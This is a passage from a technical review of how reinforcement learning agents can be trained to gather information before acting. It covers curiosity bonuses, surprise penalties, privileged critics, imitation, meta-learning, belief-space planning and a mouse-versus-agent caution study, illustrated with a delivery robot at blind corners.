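| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The disagreement bonus produced the widest coverage without noise, but adding noise cut that coverage by a third. In the one-pixel example, the models receive the same input every time. Here the random readings are also inputs for predicting the next readings, so the models keep receiving unfamiliar inputs and their predictions probably take much longer to agree. Learning progress lost only 12% of its coverage, but its results varied so much between the five runs that its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain.

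Disagreement has a more basic limitation for an agent that needs to look ahead, because it only measures uncertainty about how the world works. After thousands of trips, all five of the delivery robot's models may predict a 10% chance of a cyclist in each side street. They agree, so the bonus is zero, much as it would be for static, even though the robot still doesn't know whether there is a cyclist in this street.

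A bonus for prediction errors keeps rewarding the robot at corners. If the bonus measures surprise in bits and the robot's predictions are well calibrated, it averages 0.47 bits per street. But the robot earns the same average whether it finds out about the cyclist by swinging wide or by having the cyclist ride out in front of it.

### Curiosity in language-model training

Language models trained on reasoning problems also receive few rewards, since typically only the final answer earns one. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists bonuses for novelty or curiosity among five strategies for making such models explore.

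*CDE* (2025) gives a model a bonus when its answer contains words it considered unlikely. On its own, this would reward nonsense, so the method caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward and reduces its influence over training. If a wrong answer earns zero, its bonus is capped at zero too, so only unusual correct answers earn extra. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a penalty to stop a few extremely unlikely words from dominating the bonus.

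*Count Counts* (2025) rewards lines of reasoning that the model has rarely tried. Long texts almost never repeat exactly, so the method estimates the count, n, with a network that predicts the average of n random coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The square of that average has an expected value of 1 ÷ n, so a large output suggests a low count. The bonus led to more varied reasoning and significantly better results than strong alternatives on difficult reasoning benchmarks.

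These results show that curiosity bonuses are still useful for finding good solutions in training. They are weak evidence about looking ahead, because a mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) applies curiosity at run time instead. When its phone-operating agent is uncertain in an unfamiliar app, it retrieves outside information and writes itself a reference card, so the mechanism doesn't depend on a habit learned from a training bonus.

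### Penalising surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, argue that the real world supplies plenty of novelty by itself, and that an agent may learn more by trying to keep things predictable. During each episode, their agent estimates how likely each state is, based on the states it has met so far. On reaching a new state s, it receives

r(s) = log p(s)

and then updates the estimate. Familiar states earn more than unfamiliar ones. The agent also receives the current estimate as an input, so it can learn how its actions will affect what counts as familiar later.

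This can make a temporary surprise worthwhile. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter from changing weather. Suppose the robot has spent ten steps outdoors, where each step brings one of eight equally likely kinds of weather, and the inside of the shelter always looks the same. If the robot estimates probabilities by counting, and adds one to each count so that nothing has zero probability, its first step inside produces 4.2 bits of surprise, while another step outdoors would produce only about 3. By the eleventh step inside, the surprise has fallen to 1.4 bits. Ninety steps inside produce 67 bits in total, compared with at least 270 outdoors.

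The penalty produced protective behaviour in several simulated worlds. In Tetris, where a full board ends the game, the agent learned to play almost perfectly without receiving the game's reward. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace against the ground at the edge. Novelty-seeking agents, by contrast, built increasingly varied piles of blocks in Tetris and jumped off the cliff in the humanoid simulation.

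These worlds suit the penalty because they become less predictable when the agent does nothing useful. Berseth and colleagues check for this by comparing the entropy of the states visited by each agent and by a random agent. In a Doom level where monsters throw fireballs, minimising surprise lowered the entropy by 43.1, while seeking novelty hardly changed it. In the Atari game Berzerk, seeking novelty raised it by 17.2, while minimising surprise lowered it by only 2.9. An agent in Berzerk has to seek out variety, so a surprise penalty gives it little reason to do anything.

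### The dark room

The best-known objection to minimising surprise is that an agent could do it by going where nothing happens. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who points out that anyone who wanted to avoid surprise would stay in a dark room. The delivery robot could stay in its depot or point its camera at a blank wall. Facing the wall would make its images predictable without making the street safer.

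Supporters of active inference reply that surprise depends on what an agent expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that most animals would find being shut in a dark room very surprising, because evolution and experience have given them other expectations. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes a similar argument, adding that a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark.

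This reply doesn't work for the basic SMiRL agent, which builds its expectations from the current episode and so comes to expect the depot after an hour there. The designer can change those expectations by filling its memory with desirable states at the start. Berseth and colleagues did this with eight recordings of walking, and a simulated humanoid then learned to walk faster and with fewer falls. A delivery robot could likewise start with recordings of safe deliveries. But the designer would then be specifying the goal through the recordings, and the robot would avoid the depot only because the recordings showed other places.

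### Combining curiosity and control

A designer might hope to get the benefits of both by adding a bonus for surprise to a penalty for surprise. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why this fails if both use the same estimate of what is familiar. With weights a and b, the total is

−a log p(s) + b log p(s) = (b − a) log p(s)

so the agent simply does whichever has the larger weight. The paper trains a single network to follow both objectives separately. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) has two policies take turns controlling the same agent, with one leading it into surprising situations and the other trying to get back to predictable ones.

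The two objectives can also draw on different spans of experience. Berseth and colleagues rewarded novelty relative to everything the agent had seen in training, while penalising surprise within the current episode. Adding the novelty reward helped a humanoid stay on a treadmill longer, because exploring led it to a better way of walking. The reward brought no further benefit on the cliff, where minimising surprise already worked well.

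Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose an objective at the start of each episode. It tries both and favours the one that makes the larger difference to the entropy H of the states it visits, compared with a random agent:

feedback = |H(agent) − H(random)| ÷ H(random)

If a random agent's entropy is 10, an agent that lowers it to 9.5 gets feedback of 0.05 and one that raises it to 14 gets 0.4, so this measure favours the second. In a maze where nothing moved, an agent that minimised surprise stood still, while an agent that could switch between minimising and maximising surprise learned to seek it and consistently found the goal. In a world full of moving butterflies, an agent that minimised surprise caught them, and one that maximised it avoided them.

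The feedback measures how much the agent changes the entropy, not whether the change is good. On a small butterfly map, catching the butterflies and avoiding them changed the entropy by about the same amount, so the feedback gave little reason to prefer either. A delivery robot might change the entropy most by causing a traffic jam.

Empowerment is a more direct measure of control. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the mutual information between an agent's past actions and future states. If the delivery robot can brake, turn left or turn right, and each reliably takes it somewhere different, it has log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of empowerment. If all three lead to the same crash, it has none. Rewarding empowerment should encourage the robot to stay clear of the point of no return, if its model includes cyclists it can't see.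 Tiomkin and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate empowerment for several standard control problems, but Hugessen and colleagues note that it is hard to estimate when there are many possible states or actions.

An objective can also reward knowledge and control together by penalising uncertainty about the whole scene, including the parts out of view. *Information is Power* (2021) takes this approach, under the name information capture. The delivery robot could lower its uncertainty by looking into the side street or by closing a gate across it. Facing a wall would no longer help, because the robot would still be unsure about the street. This only works if the robot keeps track of what it can't see.

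### Whether curiosity lasts beyond training

Data collected by a curious agent can train another policy well without making that policy curious. Plan2Explore first explores without any task reward and uses what it observes to build a model of the world. The designer then supplies a reward, and a separate policy learns the task by practising inside that model. Plan2Explore nearly matched an agent that had received task rewards throughout, and it handled new tasks better. An agent trained only to make a simulated cheetah run forward failed to make it run backward or flip, while Plan2Explore's model was good enough for learning all of these tasks.

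In the final task, a new policy controls the cheetah. It benefits from what the exploring policy discovered, but its training encourages seeking information only when that improves the task reward. *Learning Awareness Models* (Amos, Dinh and colleagues, 2018) used exploration similarly with a simulated robot hand that could feel objects but not see them. Moving the hand to make the model's predictions as uncertain as possible produced data for a better model of touch, which improved control of the hand. The planner still needed an objective that touching would help achieve.

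If the same policy explores and performs the task, the bonus may still disappear before training ends. A common novelty bonus is 1 ÷ √n for a state the agent has visited n times. After 10,000 visits the bonus is only 0.01, so the final policy depends almost entirely on the task reward.

An episodic bonus, which rewards states that are new within the current episode, doesn't fade in this way. If the record of visited states resets each episode, the agent can earn the bonus for searching as easily in its last training episode as in its first. This gives it more reason to develop a lasting habit of exploring.

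Pathak and colleagues tested whether a policy learned through curiosity still works in a new place. They trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity as its only reward, then ran the policy unchanged on the next two levels. They also trained it further on each new level and trained new agents from scratch, again with curiosity alone.

| Agent | Average distance on Level 2 | Average distance on Level 3 |
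|---|---|---|
| Trained on Level 1 only | 32 | 319 |
| Trained on Level 1, then on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| Trained from scratch on the new level | 400 | 12 |

The unchanged policy did far better on Level 3 than an agent trained there from scratch, even though the level had different structures and enemies. It did badly on Level 2, which is set at night and looks very different from Level 1. More training on Level 2 fixed this, but more training on Level 3 made the policy worse there. The agent kept getting stuck at a difficult point in Level 3 and had almost nothing new to see before it, so the bonus ran out and the agent gradually lost its skills.

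Curiosity can therefore teach an agent skills that work in new places, at least when those places look enough like the ones it has explored. It can also speed up later learning. In *Doom*, agents that had first explored one map out of curiosity learned to find the goal on another map sooner than agents that started from scratch. But distance in *Super Mario Bros.* mostly reflects running, jumping and dodging enemies, so an agent could do well without ever going out of its way to seek information.

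SMiRL offers evidence closer to the delivery robot's problem because one of its agents learned to search for doors whose positions changed every episode. But neither that experiment nor the *Mario* test compared otherwise identical agents, trained with and without a curiosity bonus, on whether they discovered a decisive hidden fact in time to use it. To make that comparison, researchers would have to switch off the bonus and stop training before the test, and put the hidden fact somewhere new each time.

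## Training methods that produce looking before acting

An agent may not learn to look before acting, even with a good task and a sensible reward. Looking doesn't increase its reward until it can use what it observes, which it can only learn by looking. In the Tiger problem, an agent that doesn't yet know what the sounds mean opens a random door whether or not it listens. Its expected reward is −45 without listening and −46 after one listen, so early training discourages listening. If the agent then stops listening, it never learns that the sounds usually indicate which door is safe.

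*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a chicken-and-egg problem with a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot has a reason to search for ingredients only if it can cook with them, but it can learn to cook only if it finds them.

They study the problem in a game with two rounds. In the first round, one action reveals which action will earn a reward in the second, and the others reveal nothing. Suppose there are eight actions and eight possible answers, and the agent picks a random action 10% of the time. Once it has wrongly concluded that the revealing action isn't worth taking, it takes that action about once in 80 games and sees any particular answer about once in 640. Even then, it learns what the answer meant only if it happens to try the right action in the second round.

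Researchers have found several ways to train agents to look before acting. They can give extra information to the part of the system that judges the agent's actions, have the agent copy people who already know how to look, reward it for finding information that a better-informed agent would use, or calculate in advance how valuable a look would be.

### Critics that see what the agent cannot

Many reinforcement learning systems train one network, the policy, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow. Only the policy has to work after training, so the critic can use privileged information, such as an object's true position. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called asymmetric advantage-weighted regression (AAWR).

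The policy learns by copying recorded actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than usual. It maximises the average, over all recorded steps, of

exp(A(s, z, a) ÷ β) × log π(a | z)

Here a is the recorded action, z is what the agent has observed and remembers, and s is the true state. The second factor rises as the policy π becomes more likely to repeat the action. The first is the weight, and β sets how strongly it favours good actions. A is the action's advantage:

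A(s, z, a) = Q(s, z, a) − V(s, z)

Q is the critic's estimate of the reward after the action, and V is its estimate from the same situation before the action is chosen. When β is 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as an average action, and one with an advantage of −1 counts about a third as much as an average action.

Training has four stages:

1. People or a simple script provide demonstrations, which can be poor ones, while extra sensors record the privileged information.
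2. The critic learns to estimate Q and V from the recordings, and the policy learns to copy the actions according to their weights.
3. The policy controls the robot while the extra sensors keep running. Both networks go on learning, with half of each batch coming from the demonstrations and half from new experience.
4. The designer removes the critic and the extra sensors, and the policy works alone.

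A critic with full information can teach a policy to look because it estimates what will happen if that policy carries on, and the policy can't see the hidden state. Suppose a hidden cube is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Reaching for the correct side always succeeds, reaching for the wrong side always fails, and looking first succeeds 90% of the time. The critic therefore scores the three choices at 1, 0 and 0.9. If the recordings contain each choice equally often and V is their average, V is 0.63, and looking has an advantage of 0.27 wherever the cube is. With β at 1, looking gets a weight of 1.31, while reaching for a given side averages 0.99 over the two positions, so the policy shifts towards looking.

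The same weights can also favour gambling. With β at 0.1, a lucky reach gets a weight of 39 and an unlucky one almost nothing, for an average of about 20, compared with 14 for looking. A critic without privileged information would average the two outcomes before calculating the weight, and would give looking the higher weight at any β.

Hu and colleagues derive the privileged weights as the correct ones, but this example suggests that the practical benefit has other sources. They also show that a critic without the true state can settle on wrong values, because it learns partly from its own later estimates and its memory omits facts that affect those estimates. A critic that receives an object's position also doesn't have to learn to find the object in an image. That probably matters a good deal, since the privileged version did better even in a simulated task where the object was always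 visible.

In one physical test, a small robot arm had to pick up a piece of candy using a policy with no camera input. The policy received the candy's starting position and the arm's joint angles. The critic also received the candy's current position from a depth camera. A script that worked about 20% of the time supplied 100 demonstrations, and practice on the robot took about 20 minutes.

| Training | Grasped the candy | Grasped and lifted it |
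|---|---|---|
| Imitating successful demonstrations | 47% | 41% |
| Ordinary critic, demonstrations only | 65% | 62% |
| Ordinary critic, with practice | 71% | 55% |
| Privileged critic, demonstrations only | 88% | 71% |
| Privileged critic, with practice | 94% | 89% |

The policy had the candy's starting position, so it did not need to search. The missing information was whether the gripper was holding the candy. When the candy slipped out, the arm went back and tried again. The experiment is good evidence that a privileged critic helps a robot check by touch whether its action succeeded.

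### Why copying an all-seeing expert fails

In a simulated experiment that tested searching more directly, an arm with a narrow-angled wrist camera had to find a cube and pick it up. Hu and colleagues compared AAWR with distillation, a common method that trains an expert with privileged information, then trains a student to reproduce the expert's actions from ordinary observations.

The expert was nearly perfect, but the student's success rate stalled at 80%. The expert always had access to the cube's position and went straight to it, so it never demonstrated a search. The student learned to head for the middle of the workspace, which fails when the cube is in a corner outside the camera's view. AAWR reached 100%. Its demonstrations also went straight to the cube, but it could try other movements during 900,000 steps of practice, and it learned to scan the workspace first. Another method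 allowed the policy to use privileged information during training but penalised it for doing so. That policy's performance collapsed when the information was removed.

The delivery robot's designer could easily make the same mistake. An expert that knows which side streets are empty will pass those at full speed and brake for the others. Both kinds of corner look the same to the student, so it may learn to take every corner at a medium speed. The expert's behaviour would not teach it to swing wide to see around the corner.

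Hu and colleagues also had a full-sized arm search shelves and cabinets for a toy, using only its wrist camera. Once a detector had spotted the toy in two consecutive checks, π0 took over to pick it up. These policies learned only from demonstrations, without practice on the robot. The researchers compared them with an engineered program that visited every hiding place in a fixed order. The search score gives credit for spotting the toy, approaching it and keeping it in view.

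| Scene | Search score, AAWR / engineered | Toy picked up, AAWR / engineered | Steps to find and approach, AAWR / engineered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf with toy pineapple | 92% / 64% | 44% / 44% | 37 / 105 |
| Bookshelf with toy duck | 81% / 96% | 44% / 22% | 27 / 107 |
| Bookshelf and cabinet | 78% / 53% | 40% / 45% | 46 / 183 |
| Two bookshelves and a cabinet | 73% / 78% | 50% / 30% | 43 / 297 |

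The engineered search had the better search score in the duck scene and in the most complex scene. In the scene with one bookshelf and a cabinet, π0 picked up the toy slightly more often after the engineered search, but that difference means little because the pickup rates have standard errors of roughly 10 to 17 percentage points. The engineered search also took three to seven times as many steps, which would matter for any task with a deadline. It is a serious alternative when the robot has plenty of time and somebody can list the hiding places.

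The trained policy also depended heavily on its demonstrations. The figures for the most complex scene come from a policy trained on 50 demonstrations by one skilled operator, with a 94% success rate. When the policy was trained on 195 demonstrations by four operators, with a 60% success rate, its search score fell to 55% and its pickup rate to 20%, both worse than the engineered search. Errors in the privileged information harmed the policy less. In the duck scene, a check flagged 69% of the recordings as mislabelled by the object detector, and the policy still learned to search.

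### Copying people who have to look

Imitating people may not teach a robot to look around, even though people do so without being told. The person demonstrating a task usually stands near the robot and sees things that its camera misses. The recording then shows the arm moving straight to an object that never appeared in the images, just as it would if an all-seeing expert had controlled it.

*Vision in Action* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by showing the operator only what the robot sees. The robot's camera is mounted on a six-jointed arm that serves as its neck and follows the head movements of the operator, who wears a virtual-reality headset. The mechanical neck lags behind the operator's, which can cause motion sickness, so the system builds a 3D model of the scene and redraws the operator's view from it in less than 7 milliseconds while the neck catches up. A policy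 then learns from the recordings to move the neck and both arms together.

The robot learned to take an object out of a bag, to move a cup from a deep shelf to a saucer hidden beneath another, and to put a lime in a pot and the pot on a trivet. It had between 125 and 260 demonstrations of each task. With the same demonstrations, the policy that used the moving camera had 45% higher average success than the one that used the usual fixed chest camera and two wrist cameras. Adding the wrist cameras to the moving camera reduced success by 18%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the extra images, in which objects often blocked the view, gave the policy more to process without adding new information.

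Each task had only 10 or 20 test trials. The policy may have learned a fixed search order, since the demonstrators in the cup task always checked the lower tier first, then the upper one if necessary. The policy also has no memory, so it can search the same place twice.

Demonstrations through a headset are slow to collect. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Act, Sense, Act*, started instead with 22 hours of existing recordings of people cooking, repairing bicycles and doing other tasks with cameras on their heads. They described human and robot movements in the same terms: the position and direction of the head and both wrists, and how wide the grip was. Their model learned in three stages:

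1. From the human recordings, it learned to recognise when a step was complete, such as when the person had found the target.
2. From the same recordings, it learned how people move their heads and hands.
3. It adapted to a wheeled humanoid robot using demonstrations of each task.

For the robot demonstrations, an experimenter rearranged the scene out of the operator's sight. The operator could see the scene only once recording started, and so had to find the target during the recording. In use, the model's instruction switches from searching to fetching when the model judges that it has found the target.

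| Human recordings | Robot demonstrations per task | Average success on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 hours | 42.7% |
| 11 hours | 3.7 hours | 72.0% |
| 22 hours | 3.7 hours | 87.3% |
| 22 hours | 0.9 hours | 83.3% |

With 22 hours of human recordings and only a quarter of the robot data, the model did almost twice as well as it did with robot data alone. Without memory of the last five seconds, its success rate fell from 83.3% to 40.7%.

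The best of four rival systems succeeded 16.7% of the time, and some of the rivals' successes were luck. Two usually turned the robot's head the same way and succeeded when the target happened to be there. π0.5 found a croissant fairly quickly by moving more or less at random, but often failed to settle on it when it came into view. The researchers' own model did better on a stricter test, in which they repeatedly removed or moved the croissant for ten minutes. The robot scanned whenever the croissant was missing and fixed its gaze on it when it returned.

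These demonstrations also followed a fixed order. Operators turned clockwise to find a dustbin, and lifted the right-hand bowl first when looking for a hidden cylinder. Neither study included a point of no return or penalized the robot for looking, and the tasks were impossible without a search. A delivery robot that copied human drivers could learn to slow at blind corners, but it would probably also copy those who take them too fast to stop.

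### Learning to explore a new place

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related problems so that it can learn a new one quickly. A robot chef might practise in hundreds of kitchens, then get one chance to look round a new kitchen before it has to cook. RL² (2016) does this with a single recurrent network whose memory carries over between episodes in the same kitchen. The network learns to explore only because exploring leads to better results later. VariBAD (2019) also learns a model of how its surroundings behave. Both methods can represent the best way to explore, but they have to learn how to look at the same time as they learn how to use what they find.

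Liu and colleagues separate the two in a method called DREAM. It relies on giving each training problem an identification number, which is easy for a designer who knows which kitchen is which:

1. An encoder turns the number into a code, z, and a task policy learns to do the job with the help of z. It can learn where each kitchen's ingredients are without any search.
2. A penalty on the amount of information in z makes the encoder drop whatever the task policy doesn't need, such as the colour of the walls.
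3. An exploring policy spends one episode looking around. A decoder tries to work out z from what this policy has seen, and the policy earns a reward as the decoder improves its guess.
4. In a new kitchen, the exploring policy goes first. The decoder turns its observations into a code, and the task policy uses that code to cook.

The exploring policy's reward for each step is

log q(z | history after the step) − log q(z | history before it) − c

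where q is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct code and c is a small penalty for taking time. Suppose there are four equally likely codes and a sign reveals which one is correct. Reading it raises q from 25% to 100%, so the policy immediately earns 1.39 minus c. It earns this even if the task policy is still useless. In the maze where Ni and colleagues' transformers failed, such a reward would arrive when the agent read the sign, about 250 steps before the one at the end of the corridor. DREAM also eases a difficulty with prediction rewards, which require the designer to name the facts that matter. Here the system picks them out by learning what the task policy uses.

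In one test, agents had 20 steps to reach a goal on a grid. Coloured buses could take them close to it, but the buses' destinations changed from problem to problem, and grey buses never helped. DREAM used its exploring episode to ride the coloured buses, then took the right one to the goal. Without the penalty on z, it wasted its exploration on the grey buses. A version of RL² scored no better than an agent that never explored, and VariBAD eventually reached that same score.

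A harder test used camera images. A sign behind a barrier named one of three colours, and the agent gained 1 point for collecting the right object and lost 1 for collecting a wrong one. Only DREAM learned to read the sign. The agents that learned looking and acting together avoided all the objects and scored about zero. Avoiding them is sensible for an agent that can't yet use the sign, because guessing among three colours would lose a third of a point on average.

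An earlier method, PEARL, picks a problem it might be facing and acts as though that guess were correct. Liu and colleagues calculated that it would not learn the best way to explore even with unlimited training. An agent that already knew the right colour would never walk round a barrier to read it, and PEARL acts as though it knows the colour, so it never looks either. For the same reason, agents trained by distillation don't search.

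Liu and colleagues proved that DREAM's separate goals lead to the best possible task performance if the exploration episode is long enough and the agent can't get permanently stuck. They also proved that in their simple game DREAM needs far fewer trials than RL², by a factor that grows with the number of actions and the number of problems.

The exploring episode is also DREAM's main limitation, because nothing in it counts towards the agent's score. A delivery robot could use a practice trip to learn which corners in a new neighbourhood are blind, but not to find out about a cyclist, who will be somewhere else by the time of the delivery.

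### Planning for what the agent will learn

An agent with a good model of its world can calculate what a look is worth without learning it by trial and error. Belief-space planning does this by treating the agent's belief as part of its situation. For each possible action, the planner predicts what it might observe, updates the belief for each observation, and works out the best next action from there. If x is the visible state, b the belief and u the action, the lowest expected cost is

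V(x, b) = minᵤ { cost(x, u) + E[V(x′, b′)] }

The next belief, b′, depends on u. An action that teaches the agent something useful therefore gets credit for lowering later costs.

A planner that assumes it will learn nothing misses this credit. Suppose a car wants to merge ahead of another driver, who is equally likely to yield or to close the gap. Merging ahead scores 10 if the driver yields and −100 if not, while falling in behind scores 0. The expected score for merging ahead is −45, so the planner stays behind. But suppose the car could first edge forward, losing 1 point, and see from the response what the driver will do. It could then merge ahead half the time and fall in behind otherwise, for an expected score of 4.

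Waiting may not reduce a timid planner's uncertainty, because some information appears only when the car acts. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) models drivers who respond only when another car enters a zone ahead of them. A cautious driver then slows to open a gap, and an aggressive one speeds up to close it. Outside that zone the two drive alike, so under Bayes' rule the car's belief about which type it faces stays at 50% however long it waits. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and it closely resembles the turn-off phenomenon in control theory.

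Other planners learn the driver's intention too late. A planner might be 60% sure that the driver will yield and treat this guess as a fact. It then expects to gain 10 by merging, although the average outcome is a loss of 34, and it discovers any mistake halfway through the manoeuvre. A more careful planner prepares a response to each thing the driver might do. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls this approach passive if the planner takes its predictions of other drivers as given, and active if it models how its own movements will affect those drivers. A passive planner will respond correctly once it learns the driver's intention, but it has no reason to find out sooner.

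The exact calculation is too large for most real problems. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) approximates it with a tree of possible futures. For the first few steps, the tree branches over the other driver's possible intentions and reactions, and the planner updates its belief along each branch. After that, the planner extends each branch without updating its belief, which keeps the tree to a manageable size.

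They tested the planner in simulation on a car trying to overtake a driver who might be distracted and might prefer either lane. In one run, the car drove up the middle of the road, where the driver's reaction was more informative and a collision was easier to avoid. When the driver's preferred lane changed after six seconds, the car turned sharply and got clear. The planners that didn't plan to learn all hit the other car. In another run, the planner overtook in six seconds. One of the others was still stuck behind after ten and had not learned that the driver was willing to make room, and another took an unsafe path.

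The new planner's collision rate stayed below 15% over 100 runs at each setting, even the boldest tested. A 15% rate would be far too high for a public road, but the planners that didn't plan to learn had a worse balance between collisions and driving performance. Hu and Fisac also tried adding a bonus for reducing entropy, much as *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) does. The planner with the bonus also had few collisions but drove less efficiently. This supports the view that an agent that plans far enough ahead needs no separate reward for information.

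The main obstacle is planning time. Hu and Fisac's planner took an average of 0.48 seconds to plan each 0.2-second step with one other person on the road, and about 4 seconds with three. To handle several cars and lanes, Zhu and colleagues later used a neural network to predict 76% of the yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to change lane, which made planning 2.5 times faster on average. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses its computationally demanding planner only when needed. In one merging scenario, its controller used that planner only 8.6% of the time and still merged ahead of the other car, while planners that never probed merged behind it.

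Probing also needs a margin of safety, because it brings the car closer to someone whose intentions are unclear. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, tighten the safety limits when the car's uncertainty is high and relax them as that uncertainty falls. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), in *SHARP*, consider cars with an emergency system that can override the planner. Their planner accounts for possible future overrides, which made it more efficient in simulations based on recorded human driving.

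The same kind of planning works for questions. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), a robot that is unsure which object a person wants can ask an open question, check a particular object, move an obstacle or pick up its best guess. It chooses by predicting its uncertainty several steps ahead.

All these planners depend on their models of other people. Hu and Fisac's planner could interpret the simulated drivers' reactions well because it drew on the same game-theoretic model that the drivers followed. A real driver might not notice the car edging forward, or might brake so hard that another car hits them from behind.

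### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on what the designer already has.

| What the designer has | Method to try | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator or extra sensors that reveal the hidden fact | Privileged critic | Whether the policy gambles instead of looking |
| People who can do the task through the robot's own camera | Imitation | Whether the robot has learned only a fixed search order |
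| Many varied places, with time to explore each one safely | DREAM | Whether the facts will still be true when the task starts |
| A reliable model and fast computers | Belief-space planning | Whether each plan is ready in time |

For the delivery robot, a privileged critic is a natural starting point. A simulator already contains every cyclist's position, so the privileged information takes no extra work to get, and simulated crashes hurt nobody. Hu, Wang and colleagues trained mostly on physical robots because touch, depth and camera images are hard to simulate well enough for a policy to carry over. Simulating what a wall hides from a given position is a simpler problem of geometry, so carrying a policy over should be less difficult for blind corners. A few dozen good demonstrations would probably help more than a few hundred careless ones.

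Belief-space planning would be hard to run on the robot. At 7 m/s, the robot travels 3.4 m in the 0.48 seconds that Hu and Fisac's planner needed, which is farther than it can see into the narrowest side streets. But the designer could run the planner slowly in a simulator and train a fast policy to copy it. This should avoid the usual failure of distillation, because the planner would have no more information than the robot, so it too would have to swing wide to see round the corner.

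## Whether agents learn caution about dangers they cannot see

A delivery robot will learn to brake for a cyclist it can see, because braking prevents a crash. It has less reason to slow down at a blind corner, where slowing down usually gains nothing because the street is empty. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared trained agents with animals to find out whether the agents show this kind of caution.

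### Mice and agents in the same maze

Eight thirsty mice crossed an arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot hunted them. Lai, Espinosa and colleagues had described the set-up in *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity*. The robot started each run out of the mouse's sight. When it could see the mouse, it headed towards it. Otherwise, it searched a randomly chosen hidden spot. If the robot got close enough, it blew a puff of air at the mouse.

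The researchers also trained an agent to make the crossing in simulation. It used TD-MPC2, a reinforcement learning method that learns a model of the world, uses it to plan a few steps ahead, and estimates the reward after those steps. The agent gained 1 for reaching the goal without a capture and lost 1 if the robot caught it. Every quarter of a second, it chose a move or stayed where it was. The last column of the table describes an agent with two changes to its training.

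| | Mice | Standard agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal without capture | 86% | About 80% | Not reported |
| Runs that began with waiting | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average length of a run | 14.04 steps | 7.09 steps | 13.89 steps |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |

A run counts as waiting if the mouse or agent moved less than a tenth of the arena's width in the first six steps (1.5 seconds). The standard agent never waited, but it succeeded almost as often as the mice, so success rates alone would not have revealed the difference. Agents trained with two other common algorithms also ended up rushing.

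Han and colleagues treat staying close to the walls as another sign of caution. About 70% of the mice's runs followed the walls, and none of the standard agent's did. But Lai and colleagues found nearly the opposite in the same kind of arena, with obstacles. Their mice took varied routes while the robot was there and went back to following the walls after the researchers removed it. The mice followed the walls to evade the robot only in an arena without obstacles.

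Pausing is better evidence of caution. The mice paused near the entrance 2.8 times per run with the robot present, and 1.2 times after it was gone. All eight mice sometimes peeked round obstacles, or drew the robot towards them and then ran past it to the exit. Lai and colleagues suspect that the mice were predicting the robot's movements and planning around them. But they accept that a mouse might simply freeze when it sees the robot and run when the robot comes closer.

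### Two changes to the training

The agent stores its experiences in a replay buffer and learns from samples of them. Han and colleagues multiplied the penalty for each bad encounter in the buffer by 200, by analogy with how animals remember trauma. They also varied the share of bad encounters in each sample, and in short training runs a share of one half worked best. The larger penalty led the agent to take more varied routes and stay closer to the walls, but it still didn't wait at the entrance.

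They next tried penalising surprise, following the SMiRL method of Berseth, Geng and colleagues. The agent kept mostly to its usual routes and still didn't wait. When they added the larger penalty for bad encounters, the agent also lost much of the variety it had gained. Their explanation is that a surprise penalty applies to every unexpected change, including an escape from danger to safety.

The failure has other possible explanations. Calculating each state's probability would have taken too much computing, so the researchers penalised the prediction errors of the agent's world model instead. An agent that has made the same dash thousands of times can probably predict it well, so it incurs little penalty for dashing again. The formula in the paper also has the wrong sign. It adds −log p, which is highest for the least likely states, to the reward. The text describes a penalty, so this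 may be a misprint, but a program that followed the formula would have rewarded surprise. The failure is therefore weak evidence against surprise penalties in general.

The agent began to wait when the researchers penalised the variance of its action values, Q(s, a), the rewards it expects after taking each action a in state s. It learns these values by moving them towards a target, which the researchers changed to

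r + γ × [Q(s′, π(s′)) − α × Varₐ Q(s′, a)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the agent would choose there. The weight α was 0.1 or 0.2. The variance is large when some actions are much better than others, and the researchers saw it rise sharply when the robot appeared or came closer. The penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid such situations. The modified agent in the table had both this penalty and the 200-fold one.

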